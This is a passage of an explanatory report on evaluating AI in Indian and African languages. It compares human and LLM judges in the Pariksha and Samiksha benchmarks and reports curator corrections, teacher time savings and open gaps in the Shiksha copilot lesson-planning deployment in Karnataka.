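1.1 × 20 × *N*(*N* − 1) / 2

For the 14 Tamil models, this gives 2,002 comparisons, each needing three workers. Doubling the number of models would raise the total to 8,316. Watts and colleagues said this design would be unmanageable with hundreds of questions. Direct scoring grows more slowly, from 840 ratings for 14 models to 1,680 for 28.

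On the panel, Sitaram proposed that LLMs judge the languages and qualities they had proved good at, with some human oversight, and that people judge the rest. Developers would revisit this division as models improved. Based on Pariksha's results, one option is for an LLM to handle most of the comparisons, since these multiply fastest and it judges them fairly well, while people concentrate on direct scoring and cultural questions.

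The division would also have to differ by language. Watts and colleagues compared the human and LLM rankings using Kendall's tau, where 1 means an identical order. On direct scoring, tau was 0.91 for Telugu but 0.55 for Kannada and 0.43 for Bengali. In Marathi comparisons, tau was also high (0.82), but the LLM judge often disagreed with people about individual pairs. The LLM could therefore help someone shortlist Marathi models, but not decide whether a particular answer was good enough to send to a patient.

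The hybrid approach still needs people in every language, at least to find out where the LLM judge is reliable. *Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?* (2024) similarly found from 20,000 human judgements in eight languages that LLM judges scored too generously and needed calibrating against native speakers. Newer judges may do better, especially on simple decisions. When Garg and colleagues had native speakers check whether Gemma 4 had correctly identified refusals, agreement (kappa) was between 0.85 and 0.91 in four Indian languages but only 0.56 in Telugu. The reviewers could see Gemma's label, which may have raised agreement.

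By late 2025, Sitaram advised developers in *Towards Representative, Trustworthy and Scalable Multilingual, Multi-cultural Evaluation* to use LLM judges "sparingly", and only after comparing their judgments with people's. LLM judges still overrated answers in the pilot of Samiksha, a later community benchmark.

Safety is the hardest part of evaluation to assign to either humans or AI models. For ethical reasons, Watts and colleagues did not ask Karya's workers to read toxic material, so Pariksha's small safety test relied on GPT-4 and a list of offensive Hindi words. The list missed many toxic responses because it contained mostly basic word forms. By GPT-4's count, even the best model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, produced problematic text for about 10 percent of the Hindi prompts, but Karya's Hindi speakers did not check that figure.

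## 2024 to 2026: What classrooms, farms and community tests showed

Shiksha copilot, an assistant for teachers, is the fullest test of Ganu's approach, because she helped build it and co-wrote a large study of how teachers used it. The project began in 2023 with the Sikshana Foundation, a nonprofit that works with government schools in six Indian states. In *Shiksha copilot*, a talk proposal from that November, Ganu (2023) wrote that the team had built the assistant around teachers' needs, and that learning materials have the most impact in people's native languages.

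Teachers in Karnataka's government schools must submit written lesson plans to their superiors. The state requires each plan to follow five stages: engage, explore, explain, elaborate and evaluate. A plan used to take 45 to 90 minutes to write, and many teachers wrote by hand because they had no computer. Shiksha copilot drafts plans in this format, with activities, explanations and test questions.

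### Textbooks, translation and filters

*Shiksha Copilot* (Dennison, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team grounded the lesson plans in the state curriculum. They scanned the textbooks for four subjects in grades 5 to 10, split the text into short passages and built a searchable index. For a lesson on the reflection of light, the software finds the matching passages and gives them to GPT-4o along with the request. GPT-4o then works from the right chapter, though it can still make mistakes.

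The system writes each plan in English, and a smaller model translates it into Kannada. The team trained the translation model partly on matching sentences from the English and Kannada textbooks. They also prompted GPT-4o for activities that suit schools with little equipment. Many examples are local. One lesson explains rusting through the salty air of coastal Karnataka. Teachers liked the local examples, although some came from parts of the state that their students didn't know.

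Content filters and built-in prompts keep out inappropriate material, such as remarks about race or caste, according to Microsoft's *India's schoolteachers are drafting better lesson plans faster, thanks to a copilot*. Ganu told Microsoft Research that the team had also run "red team assessments and jailbreaking simulations", which are deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave or ignore its safeguards. She said these measures were meant to ensure that the tool "consistently produces factual and trustworthy content". In that statement, she gave no results, such as how often the attacks succeeded, and did not say whether the testers tried them in Kannada, where the safeguards of some models are weaker than in English.

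Starting with teachers was also a safeguard. Ganu said on the 2024 panel that it kept an expert in the loop, and her colleague Akshay Nambi told Microsoft that students had no direct contact with the software.

The first pilot covered just over ten schools around Bengaluru, and a later one involved 30 teachers in 30 schools. Karnataka's education minister launched the tool on October 18, 2024, with plans to train 1,000 teachers in the first phase, according to The Hindu's *Karnataka launches AI-powered digital assistant for teachers* (2024). Ganu's Microsoft Research profile now describes it as deployed for government secondary and higher secondary school teachers across neighbouring Telangana, but gives no date or number of teachers.

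### What the curators corrected

Dennison and colleagues studied the Karnataka deployment from December 2024 to March 2025. It reached 1,043 teachers in 757 schools. A team of 23 curators with degrees in the relevant subjects reviewed the plans before teachers saw them. The curators first corrected the learning objectives, then the English plan and finally the Kannada translation. Teachers could adapt their own copy of a finished plan.

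The two languages needed very different amounts of work:

| | English | Kannada |
|---|---|---|
| Curated plans in the analysis | 965 | 26 |
| Content blocks that curators edited (%) | 4.1 | 94.4 |
| Edits that changed only formatting (%) | 70.7 | 2.5 |
| Finished plans that teachers rated "very good" (%) | 87 | 81 |

The English plans had some errors, especially in multiple-choice questions, where the listed answers could be wrong or repeated. The learning objectives were often superficial. For example, the model's objectives for the reflection of light left out the types of mirror and how they form images. Curators found that once they had fixed the objectives, the rest of the plan usually needed little editing.

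The Kannada translations were often too literal. The translation model used the word for "glasses" instead of "mirrors", and the word for "uniformity" instead of "symmetry". Long sentences became ungrammatical, and English words appeared within Kannada phrases. Mathematics was worst, with edits to 99 percent of blocks.

The comparison included only 26 Kannada plans. It set GPT-4o's English writing against a different model's translation, so it does not show how well GPT-4o would have written a lesson directly in Kannada. Still, the curators' corrections clearly helped, and teachers rated the corrected Kannada plans almost as highly as the English ones.

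The need for so much correction may also have limited the supply of Kannada plans. All the teachers taught in Kannada, yet 4,064 of the 5,544 plans they created were in English, partly because they fell back on English when no Kannada version existed. The average curated Kannada plan led to about 57 teachers' copies, compared with about four for the average English one. This is probably the most important practical result for a project meant to serve people in their own language.

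It is harder to tell how careful the reviewers were. Only one curator checked each plan, and individual curators changed between 0 and 16.7 percent of the English blocks. Teachers edited 1.5 percent of their copies in the software. In interviews, they said they adapted plans in their heads or drew on other materials. That is plausible, but it means no one can tell from the logs whether they caught mistakes.

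Some material also reached teachers without review by the curators, leaving the teacher as the only expert who could check it. Teachers generated 211 question papers with the tool, and a smaller group of 146 "power users" could question two chatbots or have the AI write new plans. Dennison and colleagues gave no error rate for the question papers, even though wrong answers to test questions were one of the main problems curators found in the lesson plans.

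### Time saved, and what nobody measured

Teachers who completed surveys before and after the deployment reported spending 2.02 fewer hours a week on lesson planning. More active users saved 2.64 hours, and less active users saved 1.50. Stress from teaching demands fell by 0.72 points on a seven-point scale.

These figures come from 406 teachers, well under half of those taking part. Power users made up 24 percent of respondents but only 14 percent of all participating teachers, so the survey probably overrepresents enthusiasts. It also had no comparison group, and planning may take less time later in the school year anyway.

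The usage logs are another reason for caution about the saving of two hours a week, which comes to about 24 hours over three months. Teachers created an average of about five plans each from the curated set, and writing those by hand would have taken about eight hours, even at 90 minutes per plan. Teachers also spent less time searching for activities and test questions, which may explain some of the difference.

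Microsoft's early claims were more dramatic. One teacher told Microsoft Research that she could make a lesson plan in 60 to 90 seconds instead of 60 to 90 minutes, though that seems to exclude the time needed to read and adapt it. In the 30-teacher pilot, most respondents said preparation took five to 15 minutes, down from an hour or more, and each teacher made three or four plans a week. The larger study supports the claim about individual plans, since most teachers finished the required paperwork in under 15 minutes. But about 61 percent of users did all their planning on the platform in a single day. Many seem to have used it mainly to get through paperwork, which is a benefit, but a narrower one than the early publicity suggested.

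The product had also changed since Microsoft advertised lesson plans with images and videos. Teachers in the later study complained that the plans had no pictures, which made topics such as photosynthesis harder to teach. The team had designed the plans to work in classrooms without screens, and 88 percent of teachers opened the tool on a phone.

Teachers said they lectured less and used more activities, such as collecting leaves or visiting the village council office. The mentors who trained them noticed the same change. But staff shortages and data entry often got in the way. At one teacher's school, three teachers were handling seven classes.

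When the state launched the programme, the education minister said it would "improve the learning outcomes among students", according to Deccan Herald's *AI to train govt school teachers to improve learning outcomes*. Dennison and colleagues did not measure student learning. They also reported no safety tests, such as checks of how often the filters failed or how the chatbots handled harmful requests in Kannada. The curators' work is good evidence about accuracy and language, but it does not replace the adversarial testing that Ganu described in 2023.

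The study also found that the project had introduced many teachers to other AI tools. Of 119 who had never used ChatGPT or Meta AI, 107 had tried at least one by the end. Those tools don't come with the state textbooks or a team of curators.

### Farming advice by voice

Ganu also lists Project Gecko among the deployments she works on. Microsoft's laboratories in India and Nairobi run it with the Microsoft Research Accelerator. In Kenya, they worked on Farmer.Chat, a web app from the development organisation Digital Green. Farmers can speak to it in Kiswahili or Kikuyu, which helps those who read little. It draws its advice from farming videos contributed by local communities, which farmers already trust, much as Shiksha draws on textbooks.

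Microsoft Research reported "measurable improvements in response quality, usability, and user trust" from the first pilots but did not give the measurements, so readers cannot tell how large the improvements were or whether farmers made better decisions.

The project's tools for other developers are easier to assess. PazaBench compares 53 speech recognition and language models across 61 African languages. The team also trained speech models for six languages and tested early Kikuyu and Swahili versions with farmers. Its free guides cover speech recognition (Paza), multilingual applications (Vibhasha) and designing for different cultures (Atlas). The guides could save other developers a good deal of work, though those developers would still have to test their systems with their own users.

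### Samiksha: questions from the community

In Pariksha, Indian speakers had judged answers in their own languages. In Samiksha, communities also helped decide what the test should cover. Karya ran Samiksha with Microsoft Research India and the Collective Intelligence Project, which promotes public participation in AI governance. Ganu was not an author, but her colleagues Bali and Sitaram were.

*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025), presented at the CHI conference in 2026, described the first trial, which was on health chatbots. The researchers first interviewed five Indian health organisations, four of which already ran chatbots. The organisations wanted answers that used familiar language, took account of a person's family and did not rush to a diagnosis. They disagreed on other points. One favoured a reassuring and perhaps slightly optimistic answer,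 while another wanted complete facts with references.

Fifteen paid workers then wrote 810 questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, based on topics from the interviews. The questions included whether papaya leaves help with dengue, whether wearing jeans at night makes women less likely to have children, and how someone with diabetes can control it without tablets. Translated medical exams are unlikely to contain questions like these, which mix medicine with family advice and rumour.

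Twenty-three workers, including 12 of the question writers, rated each response for clarity, helpfulness, apparent accuracy and completeness. They also compared pairs of responses and recorded their reasons as voice notes. The researchers did not write reference answers, because that would have taken a lot of doctors' time and many questions had no single right answer.

The workers preferred Qwen3-235B overall, followed by the Indian model Sarvam-M and then Llama-3.1-405B. Two LLM judges, GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, also ranked Llama last. But GPT-4o ranked Sarvam-M above Qwen in all three languages. Sarvam-M showed no obvious bias towards its own answers, since it ranked Qwen's higher.

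On individual answers, the LLM judges' scores had a correlation of only about 0.13 with the workers' scores, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The two LLMs' scores had a correlation of about 0.40 with each other. Both LLMs gave nearly every answer high marks, whereas the workers marked answers down for missing information and small factual errors. The low correlation does not prove that the workers were right, because inconsistent human ratings would also lower it. But as in Pariksha, a developer could not rely on LLM judges to score individual answers.

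The workers found accuracy difficult to judge, and Hamna and colleagues recommended that experts assess accuracy and safety using separate criteria. The participants were a fairly narrow sample of the community, aged 19 to 36, nearly all educated beyond high school and all regular chatbot users. The test covered only single replies, so it could not measure whether a chatbot asked the follow-up questions that the health organisations had requested.

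The project has since grown to more than 25,000 questions in 11 languages and six subject areas, with over 100,000 human evaluations, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit*. Experts now check a sample of the community's judgements. The article gives the example of a woman who asks, in a mix of Hindi and English, how to stay safe from a violent husband without sending him to jail. A chatbot replies in English with the relevant section of the law, which is accurate but ignores what she asked. A better answer might give her a confidential helpline number, or explain that she can seek a protection order without having him jailed.

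### The New Delhi commitments and thousands of languages

In February 2026, AI companies made two voluntary commitments at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. They agreed to publish anonymised information about how people use their systems, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). They also agreed to strengthen multilingual and contextual evaluations so that AI works better across languages, cultures and real uses. Greater Kashmir reported that the signatories included global companies and Indian developers, Sarvam among them.

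The second commitment addresses a gap, because most developers had published no safety results in more than one language. But companies can choose their own tools and evaluation methods, according to Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*, so one might run a translated exam and another a community test like Samiksha. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, welcomed the commitment but warned that it could become a formality. They called for independent evaluations and for companies to publish the results of their own evaluations.

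The day after the commitments, Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, spoke at the launch of a research network on trustworthy AI in the Global South. She asked how Samiksha's careful, community-led work could extend to "thousands of languages and probably millions of different cultural settings", according to Digital Watch's transcript, *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). She added that companies need to repeat such tests after release because a system's behaviour may change.

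As with Pariksha, paying the workers is probably not the main obstacle. Samiksha paid 10 rupees per question and 20 rupees per evaluation. With one worker judging each item, the pilot's 270 questions and three models would cost about 35,000 rupees per language, or roughly $400. A thousand languages would cost about $400,000, a small sum for a company of Microsoft's size.

Finding and training the people is harder. The five health organisations volunteered their time, and coordinators tutored workers individually because writing realistic questions was new to them. Karya already had a network of workers in India, but many languages have no such network. Chenai Chair, who directs the Masakhane African Language Hub, told the same meeting that Masakhane was working on only 50 of more than 2,000 documented African languages.

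Hamna and colleagues suggested having LLM judges rank the models and people check the riskiest answers, much as Sitaram had proposed in 2024. In their pilot, this would have correctly eliminated Llama, but GPT-4o would then have picked a different winner from the workers. The approach may also be least reliable in low-resource languages, where a judge is likely to have the same weaknesses as the models it scores and few people are available to check it.

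### Ganu's current research

At her laboratory's 2026 academic summit, Ganu took part in the session on multimodal AI, and Sitaram spoke in the session on inclusive AI. Ganu's Microsoft Research profile lists two projects on agent safety: TAMAS, which tests how well agents withstand attacks, and SafeAgents, which evaluates the safety of autonomous agents. The profile does not list the languages either project covers.
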